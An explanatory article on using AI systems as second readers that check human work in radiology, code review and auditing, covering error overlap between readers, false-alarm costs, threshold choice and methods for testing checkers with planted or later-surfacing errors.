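# AI as a Second Reader of Human Professional Work, and What Makes a Good Checker

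## What a second reader does and the terms used to judge one

A second reader is a person or system that examines work someone else has already judged and reports possible errors in it. The term is common in radiology, where a second doctor reviews a scan, but programmers and accountants have long done the same job under other names. AI systems now do it too, and the people who rely on them need to know how often they miss errors and how they affect the judgement of the person whose work they check.

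A case from Nairobi shows what a second reader does. A four-month-old boy came to a clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose, and Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer (a clinician who sees patients alone, much as a nurse practitioner does), thought he had a cold. Then a yellow box appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh, and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. The box came from AI Consult, which *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes as a safety net for clinicians. The program worked only from Njeri's notes, and its only contribution was to give her a reason to check the boy again.

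In this story, Njeri is the generator, the person or system that produces the work or the first judgement. AI Consult is the second reader, or checker. An AI checking a human is called reverse oversight because the usual concern is with people checking AI.

One good catch is weak evidence about a tool, though, because news stories rarely cover its errors. These include false alarms, such as flagging a baby who has a fast pulse but a healthy heart, and misses, such as failing to mark a defect with a yellow box.

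### Second checks before AI

Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, trace the idea of reader variation to tuberculosis screening in the late 1940s. Researchers comparing four kinds of chest film found that the readers differed from one another more than the films did, and they advised having at least two people read every film independently.

Breast screening in Europe now works this way. The European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer (ECIBC) suggests using two readers rather than one in organised programmes, though this is only a conditional recommendation, based on evidence of moderate certainty. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

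In Norway two radiologists score each breast separately, from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both give only 1s, the case gets no further review. If either gives a 2 or more, they discuss the case, consult a third radiologist if they cannot agree, and decide whether to call the woman back for tests. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women through this system. Screening found 3,024 cancers, and in 697 of them (23%) one of the two radiologists had scored the images as normal, which is a strong argument for having a second reader. But another 911 cancers were found between screening rounds, and in 117 of those women at least one radiologist had raised a suspicion that was then dismissed in discussion. The analysis was by woman, so the suspicion and the later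 tumour may not have been in the same place. Still, a correct suspicion can be lost if the radiologists who settle the disagreement dismiss it.

In British breast screening, the second reader starts without the first reader's opinion but may choose to look at it, as *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) explains. If the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, in which a third reader looks at the mammograms and both opinions, and decides. Some screening programmes instead follow an "or" rule, under which one positive reading is enough. Researchers have also tried pseudo-arbitration, in which the third reader judges the case without knowing what the dispute is about. In a 1978 chest X-ray experiment, one of those Geijer and Geijer collected, pseudo-arbitration worked better than the other ways of combining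 readers and cut errors by 37%.

In code review, a programmer proposes a change to the software, and a colleague reads the old and new lines side by side, then approves the change or asks for revisions. Teams usually wait for this approval before merging the change into the shared code. The reviewer sees the author's solution from the start, and usually the author's name and explanation as well.

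A company's managers prepare its accounts, and outside auditors test them. The auditors check a sample of entries rather than all of them, trace entries back to invoices and contracts, ask banks to confirm balances, and spend most of their effort where a misstatement would be large enough to mislead an investor. They then issue an opinion on the accounts as a whole, with reasonable rather than absolute assurance. An auditor can therefore do the job properly and still leave small errors in the books, a standard that would be hard to accept for someone reading a mammogram.

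### Where the AI stands in the workflow

An AI can enter the work at four points, and people often use "second reader" loosely for more than one of them.

AI can come before the human reader, as in triage, where software screens incoming scans and moves the urgent ones up the list. Kocak and Cuocolo (2026), in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, cite a hospital deployment in which this cut the average wait for a report on scans showing a blood clot in the lung from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. Triage is useful, but it doesn't check a radiologist's judgement, because the radiologist hasn't read the scan yet.

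The AI can show its marks on the image while the radiologist reads it. Because the radiologist forms a judgement with those marks in view, it is hard to say afterwards which of them found what.

The AI's check can come after the human's judgement but before that judgement is final. AI Consult works this way, as does software that compares a radiologist's written report with what it detects in the image and alerts only when the two disagree. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) makes the same distinction for detection software. It recommends testing a "second reader" device in sequence, with the doctor reading the case unaided before seeing the software's output. For a device meant for use during the doctor's reading, the software's marks are available throughout, and the unaided reading takes place in a separate session at least four weeks apart so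 that memory of the cases fades.

The second read can also come after the report has been signed off and sent out. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli* describes such a re-read of 1,534 heart scans, which found clots that the original reports had missed.

Only the last two positions are second reading in the strict sense, because a judgement has to exist before anyone can find an error in it. Kocak and Cuocolo put both in one category. It seems better to separate them because the remedies are so different. Before sign-off, the radiologist rewrites a sentence, but afterwards someone has to telephone the patient, who may already have had the wrong treatment or none.

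The borders between these roles are not always clear. A clinician who expects an alert may begin to wait for it before thinking hard, which turns the checker into an aid even though the software has not changed. In other designs, the AI is formally the second reader but does little error-finding. In one that Kocak and Cuocolo describe, the AI's reading counts only when it agrees with the first radiologist's, and every disagreement goes to a second human. A simulation on more than 280,000 mammography examinations suggested that this could avoid up to 87% of second human readings. The purpose is to save labour, so a good result would not show that the AI is good at catching mistakes.

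It is still unclear how much AI will replace human double reading. In November 2026, England launched a £10 million trial of AI-assisted breast screening, planned to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Counting misses and false alarms

The basic measures all come from four counts. The counts in the table come from *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 mammograms. Two people read each mammogram, neither knowing the other's opinion. The first reader is scored against the cancers that the two readers found between them.

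| | Cancer found | No cancer found |
|---|---:|---:|
| First reader recalled the woman | 616 | 2,312 |
| First reader did not recall her | 82 | 96,003 |

The 82 real findings that the reader did not report are misses, or false negatives. The 2,312 reports of something that was not there are false alarms, or false positives. Three ratios follow.

- Sensitivity is the share of real findings that the reader reports, here 616 of 698, or 88%. (Computer scientists call it recall, which is awkward in a field where recall means calling a woman back.)
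- Specificity is the share of cases with nothing to find that the reader leaves unflagged, here 96,003 of 98,315, or 97.6%.
- Precision is the share of the reader's reports that are right, here 616 of 2,928, or 21%.

A reader can be right about nearly every healthy woman and still be wrong in four recalls out of five. Only about seven women in a thousand had a cancer to find, so wrongly recalling even a small share of the rest can produce far more false recalls than correct ones.

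The second reader called back another 612 women, and 82 of them had cancer. That is a precision of 13%, or six to seven false alarms for each extra cancer. One would expect lower precision at this stage, because the first reader has already flagged the more obvious cases. The Norwegian data fit that explanation. Invasive tumours that only one radiologist had flagged had a median diameter of 11 mm, compared with 14 mm for those that both had flagged. These ratios don't determine whether finding 82 more cancers justifies 530 needless recalls.

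The 88% is also inflated, because any cancer that both readers missed is counted as a healthy woman in the bottom right cell. Every such score depends on a reference standard, the answers treated as correct when scoring readers, and two readers' joint findings are a poor one. Biopsy, years of follow-up or an expert panel are better, though each is imperfect. A tester can avoid the problem with a planted error, a known mistake inserted into the work to see whether the checker finds it. The right answer is then certain, but the test is somewhat artificial.

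The figure of most interest for a checker is its rescue rate, the share of the first reader's errors that it catches. This can't be calculated from the table, which includes a first reader's miss only if the second reader caught it, so the rate would always be 100%. Error overlap, which is how often both readers are wrong on the same case, lowers the true rate. In Norway, both radiologists had given a normal score in 735 of the 911 cancers that emerged between screenings. Many of those tumours were probably not visible at the time, so that count overstates the overlap. In reviews cited by Martiniussen and colleagues, 20 to 25% of such cancers were visible on the earlier images, even to reviewers who knew that a cancer had followed.

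### What human second readers found

Geijer and Geijer's 2018 review gives a baseline from before the current AI systems. They searched the literature in January 2017 and kept 46 studies of human double reading. The rate of significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4% to 22%. They excluded studies that dealt only with mammography or only with screening, so the range does not apply to the programmes above.

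The spread has a lot to do with who did the second reading and which cases they read. The lowest rate came from specialists in brain imaging who re-read 1,081 emergency head scans and found four clinically significant errors. The highest came from radiologists at a children's hospital who reviewed 773 cases referred by other hospitals and had major disagreements with 22%. Rates tended to be low when colleagues with similar training checked each other's work. In one department, neuroradiologists re-read 1,000 of each other's cases and disagreed significantly on 2%.

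A discrepancy is not necessarily an error. When the second reader was more specialised, studies usually treated that reader as the reference standard, so every disagreement counted against the first reader. This assumption was often fair. In the children's hospital study, the second reading was more accurate in 90% of the cases with a known final diagnosis, but not in the other 10%. Many discrepancies also make no difference to the patient's care. In a study of 512 abdominal and pelvic trauma scans, the second reader disagreed with 30% of the reports, while care changed in 2.3%.

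Double reading generally found more abnormalities but also produced more false alarms. In breast MRI, it raised sensitivity from 80% to 91% and lowered specificity from 88% to 81%. Older detection software showed the same pattern. In a small study of 457 lung nodules in nine patients, one radiologist found 54% of the nodules, two found 67%, and one radiologist with the software found 79%, with more false positives.

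Geijer and Geijer were unenthusiastic about double reading everything, mostly because of the labour. Norwegian departments that double-read a third of their studies spent an estimated 20 to 25% of all working hours doing so. A cheap AI checker seems to answer only part of that objection, since someone still has to read its alerts and decide whether to act on them.

### What to ask of a checker

A good checker should miss few errors, should not defer to the person it checks, and should not distort that person's judgement. The checker's sensitivity when tested alone measures only the first of these.

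Deference is agreeing with a human's judgement because the human made it, against the evidence in the case. People are prone to something like it. De Vries and colleagues examined 83,265 sets of Scottish mammograms and found that second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. For four of the ten readers the researchers could test, agreement with the same partners shifted depending on who read first. That is hard to explain if everyone was reading independently, even if experienced readers are easier to agree with. The researchers had no record of who had looked at the first opinion. It is also less clear whether the pattern does harm, because closer agreement had no significant link with the rate of cancer detection.

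The usual protection is a blind first pass, in which the checker judges the case before it sees the human's answer. This is easy with a mammogram but much harder with a code change or a set of accounts, where the human's answer is itself what the checker has to examine.

A checker can distort a human reader's judgement through anchoring, which is the tendency to lean toward an answer one has already seen. For example, a confident false alarm can lead a doctor to abandon a correct reading. Kocak and Cuocolo expect less anchoring when the doctor sees the AI's output only after committing to a view. They also expect the doctor to stop paying attention to the alerts if too many are wrong.

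## When a second reader reduces errors, worked out in probabilities

An error gets through double reading only if the human misses it and the checker then misses it too. The chance of that is

P(both miss) = P(human misses) × P(checker misses, given that the human missed).

The probability that both readers miss an error is the probability that the human misses it multiplied by the probability that the checker misses it given that the human did. This holds for any pair of readers. The checker doesn't affect how often the human misses errors, so its benefit depends entirely on how often it catches the ones the human missed. Its overall miss rate is a different measure because it also includes errors the human found.

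Suppose 200 of 10,000 items contain something to find. The human finds 160 and misses 40, a miss rate of 20%. The checker, tested alone, finds 150 and misses 50, a miss rate of 25%. If their misses are independent, both readers miss 20% × 25% = 5% of the findings, or 10. If the checker catches only half of the human's 40 misses, both miss 20% × 50% = 10%, or 20. The checker still finds 75% overall in this second case, because it also finds 130 of the 160 that the human found.

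The overall score barely limits how large or small the benefit can be here. A checker could reach 150, a sensitivity of 75%, by finding all 40 of the human's misses and 110 of the 160 the human found, or by finding 150 of those 160 and none of the misses. The rescue rate is 100% in the first case and zero in the second.

### What the false alarms cost

Suppose the checker also flags 5% of the 9,800 error-free items, raising 490 false alarms. To keep the sums simple, assume the human raised none. The 130 flags that agree with the human change nothing, so the human has 510 new flags to review, of which 20 are right, a precision of 3.9%.

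This is mostly because the remaining errors are rare. After the human's reading, only 40 items in 10,000 have an uncaught error, so even a checker that found all of them would have a precision of just 7.5% at this false-alarm rate. For half of its new flags to be right, a checker that catches 20 errors could wrongly flag only 20 of the 9,800 other items, or 0.2%. The human second readers in the blinded mammography study reached 13% precision on much rarer errors because they wrongly recalled only about one in 180 of the healthy women the first reader had cleared.

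A more careful first reader lowers the checker's precision. If the human had missed 10 things instead of 40, and the checker again caught half, it would raise five useful flags and the same 490 false ones. Someone comparing two departments on precision alone might wrongly conclude that the software works badly in the one with more careful readers.

A flag also does nothing until someone acts on it. If the human accepts 80% of the useful flags and 2% of the false ones, that fixes 16 errors and creates about 10. After looking through 510 flags, the human has gone from 40 errors to about 34, of which 24 are misses and about 10 are new false alarms. If the human accepted 3.3% of the false flags instead of 2%, the checker would create as many errors as it removed, and a person working through the list would hardly notice the difference between those two rates.

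Counting errors this way treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is rarely true. A missed tumour usually matters far more than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

### Moving the threshold

Many checkers give each item a score and flag those above some threshold. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, note that designers can often cut a detection tool's misses sharply if they accept more false alarms, though too many may make the tool useless. The middle row below repeats the example so far. The other rows are invented to show this trade-off, with the human accepting flags at the same rates as before.

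| Threshold | Other items flagged | Useful flags | False flags | Errors fixed | Errors created |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 1% | 10 | 98 | 8 | 2 |
| Middle | 5% | 20 | 490 | 16 | 10 |
| Loose | 15% | 28 | 1,470 | 22 | 29 |

The strict and middle settings each remove about six errors on balance, but the strict one requires roughly a fifth of the reading. The loose setting finds the most errors but leaves the work with more errors than it had at the start. Going from strict to middle adds 39 false flags for each additional useful one, and going from middle to loose adds about 122.

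If one miss does as much harm as ten false alarms, though, the loose setting is best. So the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and a hospital and a software team could reasonably set the same checker differently.

The fixed acceptance rates are probably the weakest assumption in the table. People who have just dismissed a hundred false flags may not check the next one carefully. If the human accepted only half of the useful flags at the loose setting, they would fix 14 errors, fewer than at the middle setting.

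### Why two readers miss the same things

So far the example has assumed that the checker does worse on the human's misses than on everything else. The best-known explanation for this pattern comes from software engineering in the 1980s. Engineers hoped to make critical programs safer by having separate teams each write their own version from the same specification, then running the versions side by side and taking a majority vote. If each version failed on one input in a thousand, and the failures were independent, two particular versions would both fail on only one input in a million.

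Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that independent work does not lead to independent failures. For each input, let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. If you pick two programmers at random, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

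If two versions chosen this way failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails, under another it has a 0.6 chance, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall. The coins don't affect each other, but because they are tossed under the same condition, both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

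Differences in difficulty can produce the overlap in the example. Suppose 40 of the 200 findings are hard and 160 are easy. The human misses 70% of the hard ones and 7.5% of the easy ones, or 28 + 12 = 40. The checker misses 65% and 15%, or 26 + 24 = 50. Suppose also that the two readers' misses are independent within each group. On average, both then miss 18.2 hard findings and 1.8 easy ones, or 20 in all, twice the 10 that multiplying the overall rates predicts. Most of the human's misses are hard findings, so they are a harder set for the checker than the full 200, on which it scored 75%.

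Even when programs rarely fail, their failures can overlap heavily if they fall on the same few inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If the versions failed independently, a vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it would take seventeen versions. They had no data on how difficulty varies in practice.

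*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more, with a carefully checked reference program supplying the right answers.

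Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if their failures had been independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is fine in exact arithmetic but goes wrong at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, as Eckhardt and Lee's account would suggest. Knight and Leveson also raise the possibility that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The same could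 happen in other human work if people catch their own careless slips before a second reader sees it.

Versions that share a mistake do not always fail on the same tests. The cosine mistake made each of the four versions that contained it fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times. Knight and Leveson studied just one small program, and they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless.

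Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They varied the model, the agent software around it and the programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The researchers trace many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so using a checker from a different company may not eliminate shared failures.

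A majority vote among three of the programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. But the reported figures imply that if the failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once in the million tests. The overlap therefore removed about a third of the reduction that independence would have brought. A second reader may reduce errors by less than this, because someone has to judge whether each of its flags is right, which a vote doesn't require.

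### Choosing a checker with different weaknesses

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied Eckhardt and Lee's argument to checking. For each fault in a program, a checking method has some chance of missing it. When two methods work separately,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the faults that are hard for A are also hard for B. If A's hard faults tend to be easy for B, it is negative, and the pair does better than independence predicts.

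Running the same method twice can't catch more errors than independence would predict, because errors that were hard to catch the first time are just as hard the second. In the running example, the checker's first pass leaves 20 of the human's misses uncaught, nearly all of them hard. A second pass with the same miss rates would find about eight more. Even that estimate is generous because it treats the second pass as a fresh attempt, whereas software that gives the same output every time would find none.

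Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the argument with an experiment on railway signalling programs. Researchers trained students either to read the code or to test it by running it, and kept the results of 27 code readers and 36 testers. Each of two programs contained eight planted faults. In one program, the combined methods would miss 19.9% of faults, close to the 19.4% expected if the two methods missed faults independently. In the other, they would miss 17.9%, compared with an expected 21.7%. In that program, 94% of the testers missed one particular fault, but only 15% of the code readers did.

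In the second program, two rounds of code reading would leave 25.3% of the faults, while one round of reading and one of testing would leave 17.9%, even though testing was the weaker method on its own. But the evidence is weak, because each program had only eight faults. Also, no student did both reading and testing, so the combined figures come from multiplying the two groups' miss rates for each fault.

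Strigini and colleagues make a similar point about a radiologist reading mammograms with software marks in view. Their numbers are made up, though they describe the orders of magnitude as realistic. In their example, 90% of the cancers are easy and 10% are difficult. The radiologist misses 14% of the easy cancers that the software has marked and 18% of those it has not. For difficult cancers, the figures are 40% and 90%. The designers can reduce the software's misses by a factor of ten on either the easy cancers or the difficult ones.

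| Software | Cancers the software misses | Cancers the radiologist misses with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Improved on easy cancers | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| Improved on difficult cancers | 6.7% | 17.1% |

The version that misses the fewest cancers on its own hardly helps, because radiologists find most easy cancers with or without a mark. A developer who chose by that score would choose the wrong version. Even with perfect software, these radiologists would miss 16.6% of cancers, because they sometimes dismiss a correct mark.

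Real data of this kind would be harder to interpret. Strigini and colleagues warn that a group of "difficult" cancers may include some that both the software and the radiologist find and others that both miss. The software's marks would then seem to help even if the radiologist ignored them.

### Measuring the overlap before buying

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes a paired-error audit for hospitals considering a large language model as a check on diagnosis. The audit measures how much the clinicians' and the model's errors overlap on the hospital's own cases. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then gives the same information to a fixed version of the model and scores both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance. The paper's worked example has 1,000 cases.

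| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of cases, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases. The 1.5% rate of shared errors is 2.1 times that.

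The model is wrong in 15 of the 95 cases in the row of clinician errors, or about 16%, compared with 6.6% of the cases the clinician gets right and 7.5% of cases overall. Its error rate is therefore about twice the overall rate in the cases where the clinician needs it.

The model is still right in 80 of the 95, a potential rescue rate of 84%. Under independence the rate would be 92.5%, so the overlap means about eight fewer rescues. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected under independence, and this model would fail. That rule seems rather blunt when used alone, because the checker in the earlier example also had twice the expected overlap but caught only half of the human's misses. The ratio measures how far a pair departs from independence, but a hospital also needs to know how many errors the model could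 catch.

Catching these errors is not automatic either. The model and the clinician disagree in at least 140 cases, and the clinician is right in 60 of them. Always siding with the model would reduce the error rate only from 9.5% to 7.5%, while always choosing correctly between the two would reduce it to 1.5%. Amoei and colleagues would send disagreements to an independent second clinician, who would review about one case in seven here. They would also repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, since the first version measures only the errors the model could catch.

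Sample size is a serious obstacle. The 1.5% is based on 15 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. Amoei and colleagues calculate that at these error rates, a pair whose errors were independent would pass the test in just 3% of 1,000-case audits. Such a pair would produce about seven shared errors on average, and the interval would fall wholly below the limit only if an audit happened to find about two. With 20,000 cases, the pair would still pass only 60% of the time. Few hospitals are likely to have the staff to determine the right answer in that many cases, and they would have to repeat the work after each major model update.

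All these figures are illustrative. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a table for its own clinicians and a fixed language model. They expect some overlap in practice, partly because lesions that radiologists find difficult on mammograms have also proved difficult for AI.

### How auditors multiply risks

Financial auditors have long used a formula of the same shape:

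audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

The definitions come from *AS 1101* (2010), a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of American listed companies. Inherent risk is the risk that an item in the accounts is materially misstated, before any controls are applied. Control risk is the risk that the company's own checks will fail to prevent or catch the misstatement, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss it. The company's controls act as a first reader, and the auditor as a second.

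The PCAOB's *AS 2315* gives an example in which the auditor accepts a 5% audit risk, sets inherent risk at the maximum of 1.0, and judges that the controls would miss a material misstatement half the time. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5) = 10%. That limit applies to two kinds of work combined. If analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's sales with last year's, have a 30% chance of missing the misstatement, the detailed tests of individual entries can miss it up to 33% of the time, since 0.30 × 0.33 is about 0.10.

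The standard describes these risks as "independent", yet it defines the risk for the detailed tests as the chance of missing a misstatement that every earlier check has missed. If auditors estimate every risk in that conditional way, they can multiply the risks without assuming independence, by the same rule as for two readers. They need that assumption only if they estimate each risk in isolation. But if an employee forges invoices to get past the company's controls, the forgeries will probably make the misstatement harder for the auditor to find too. If the auditor's procedures miss 10% of misstatements in general but 30% of those that got past the controls, the true audit risk in the example is 15%, three times the intended level.

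Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) gives the example of two firms with identical controls, one of which is inherently riskier. An auditor who looks only at the controls will assign both firms the same control risk, but the riskier firm should get a higher one, because more misstatements mean more chances for one to slip through. Auditors seem to make some adjustment of this kind. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, asked 124 senior auditors and managers to rate eight cases, and found that those who rated inherent risk higher also tended to rate control risk higher, though this correlation can't show that they adjusted by the right amount.

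An auditor who gets this wrong can end up skipping a test altogether. In the PCAOB's table, if controls would miss 10% of misstatements and analytical procedures would miss 30%, together they would miss 3%. That is under the 5% limit, so the detailed tests may be unnecessary. But if the analytical procedures actually miss 80% of what the controls let through, the risk is 8%, and the auditor has skipped the tests that could have reduced it.

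## How a checker is tested, and why a generator's score is not enough

To score a generator, a tester gives it typical problems and marks the answers. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists and ran five AI agents on them. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. Every problem has an answer to mark, so a single score of 98% sums up the result fairly well.

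A single score isn't enough to judge a checker. If 1% of items contain an error, a program that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, and one that flags everything catches every error, but both are useless. A tester therefore has to report both how many errors the checker catches and how many false alarms it raises, at the same stated threshold. The test should also use errors that a competent person has already missed. A blank report on clean work looks the same as a blank report on work with an error in it, so a tester can't mark it from the output alone.

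*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) argues that skill at writing code does not predict skill at reviewing it. In a test of 350 proposed code changes, eight models found only 15 to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, while the top models of the time solved around 70% of the tasks in a well-known test of bug fixing. The comparison is rather loose, because fixing a reported bug and matching a reviewer's comments are different tasks, and a model can make a good comment that no human made. Kumar also didn't test whether models that are better at writing code are better at reviewing it.

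Better generators are probably better checkers too. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 caught 47.7% of known bugs in February 2026 and Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% in July. A generator's score may therefore help in ranking possible checkers. But a hospital or software team can't use it to work out how many errors the checker will miss or how many false alarms staff will have to read.

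### Verification bias

Suppose a checker reads 10,000 items and flags 500, and staff confirm that 150 of those flags are right. Its precision is 30%. Staff have not checked the other 9,500 items, so its sensitivity is unknown. It is 100% if those items contain no errors and 13% if they contain 1,000.

Verification bias arises when people verify only the flagged cases and treat the rest as clean. It is common in medicine because doctors have good reason not to biopsy a patient whose scan looks normal. The 88% sensitivity given earlier for the first mammography reader was an overestimate for a similar reason.

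Staff can look for missed errors by opening a random sample of the unflagged items, but they need a large sample when errors are rare. If they open 300 of the 9,500 and find nothing wrong, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%. (When a sample contains no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the sample size.) That would be 95 missed errors, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 61% to 100%. A sample of 3,000 with no errors would raise the lower figure to about 94%, but staff would have to read almost a third of the unflagged items.

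Testers usually use shortcuts to count the errors a checker misses. They plant errors, wait for missed ones to surface, ask experts, or use the overlap between two readers' findings to estimate how many errors both missed.

### Planted errors

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 to find objective mistakes in published AI research papers, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. One model lists possible mistakes, and a second removes those it classifies as false alarms. In one paper, the checker correctly flagged a dataset described as having 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million.

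To measure precision, the researchers took 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, examined all 316 flags in them, and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. This is high for a checker, though the researchers were judging their own tool, and papers with a serious flag may not be typical. They examined only what the checker had flagged, so this figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed.

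To measure how often the checker missed mistakes, they chose five of their own papers, made three copies of each, and planted six mistakes in every copy, 90 in all. Some were miscalculations or wrong citations that any careful reader could spot, while others required specialised mathematics. They ran the checker on each copy three times, and on average it found 60.0% of the planted mistakes.

| Type of planted mistake | Share found |
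|---|---:|
| Mathematics or formula | 66.7% |
| Table or figure | 61.9% |
| Text | 55.9% |
| Cross-reference | 53.8% |

The ranking may not mean much. Each type had only about 22 mistakes on average, so chance could easily produce a gap of 13 points.

Combining the two measurements gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes a paper contains. Across 2,500 papers, the checker flagged an average of 4.66 possible mistakes per paper. If 83.2% of these are real, it found about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. If those are 60% of the total, the average paper has about 6.5 mistakes and the checker misses about 2.6 of them.

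That estimate is reliable only if planted mistakes are as hard to find as natural ones, which is doubtful. The mistakes in a published paper got past its authors and peer reviewers, who presumably removed many of the easy ones. Nobody screened the planted mistakes this way, so 60% may be too high. On the other hand, people who plant mistakes in their own papers may choose subtler ones than they would make by accident.

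Results on planted errors can differ greatly from results on natural ones. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models judged short programs and passed only about 1% of those with planted bugs. In Yang and colleagues' test on real software projects, the best agent missed 36% of the bugs that had escaped human review. Much of that gap probably comes from the size of the code rather than from the planting, but a buyer who saw only the 1% figure would still expect far too much of a checker on real projects.

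A tester also needs clean cases, and these can differ from the faulty ones in ways unrelated to errors. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a test built from real code changes, warns that models can use the number of commits or changed lines to tell which changes need work, without understanding the code. It therefore adjusts for such differences.

Planted errors make misses easy to count, but false alarms are harder to count because a flag that matches no planted error may point to a natural error in the work. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents find planted defects in apps, therefore audits 20 unmatched reports from each agent. An agent running Claude Opus in Anthropic's Claude Code software submitted 237 reports, while the same model in a simpler setup submitted 383. The Claude Code agent found more of the planted defects and had higher precision, so a longer list of flags is not necessarily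 more thorough.

### Waiting for missed errors to surface

In breast screening, the usual measure of misses is the number of interval cancers, those found between screening rounds in women whose last screen led to no diagnosis. In the Norwegian programme described earlier, sensitivity is 77% if all 911 interval cancers count as misses, and 93% if only the quarter that may have been visible on the previous images count.

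This matters less when researchers compare two ways of reading in similar groups of women, because both groups should have about the same number of invisible tumours. The Swedish MASAI trial, covered in a later section, uses interval cancers in this way. The main drawback is the wait for results, since the vendor may have replaced the software by then. The count can also exclude slow-growing tumours that a reader misses, because those found at the next screening round never become interval cancers.

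Software teams can use bug reports in the same way. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the code was merged and missed the other half, which were found later. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, which ranked its own comments by severity.

| Comments read per change | Bugs that reviewers had caught | Bugs that had escaped review |
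|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 48.3% | 36.2% |
| 3 | 71.2% | 55.4% |
| 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| 10 | 86.0% | 68.6% |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for a second reader. All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the escaped bugs, as one would expect if people and models find the same bugs hard. The overall score of 71.9% is the average of the two figures for five comments. A team that already reviews its code should expect a score closer to 64.2%, if its own missed bugs resemble these.

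Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. They add the 50% that human reviewers caught to the agent's 64.2% of the other half. The 50% comes from how they assembled the test, and the total assumes that someone reads five comments on every change and acts on all the correct ones.

The number of comments a developer reads works as a threshold here, but the test doesn't measure false alarms. On changes with an escaped bug, the agent wrote 6.8 comments on average, and roughly one in ten matched the bug. The others could be false alarms or correct warnings about something else.

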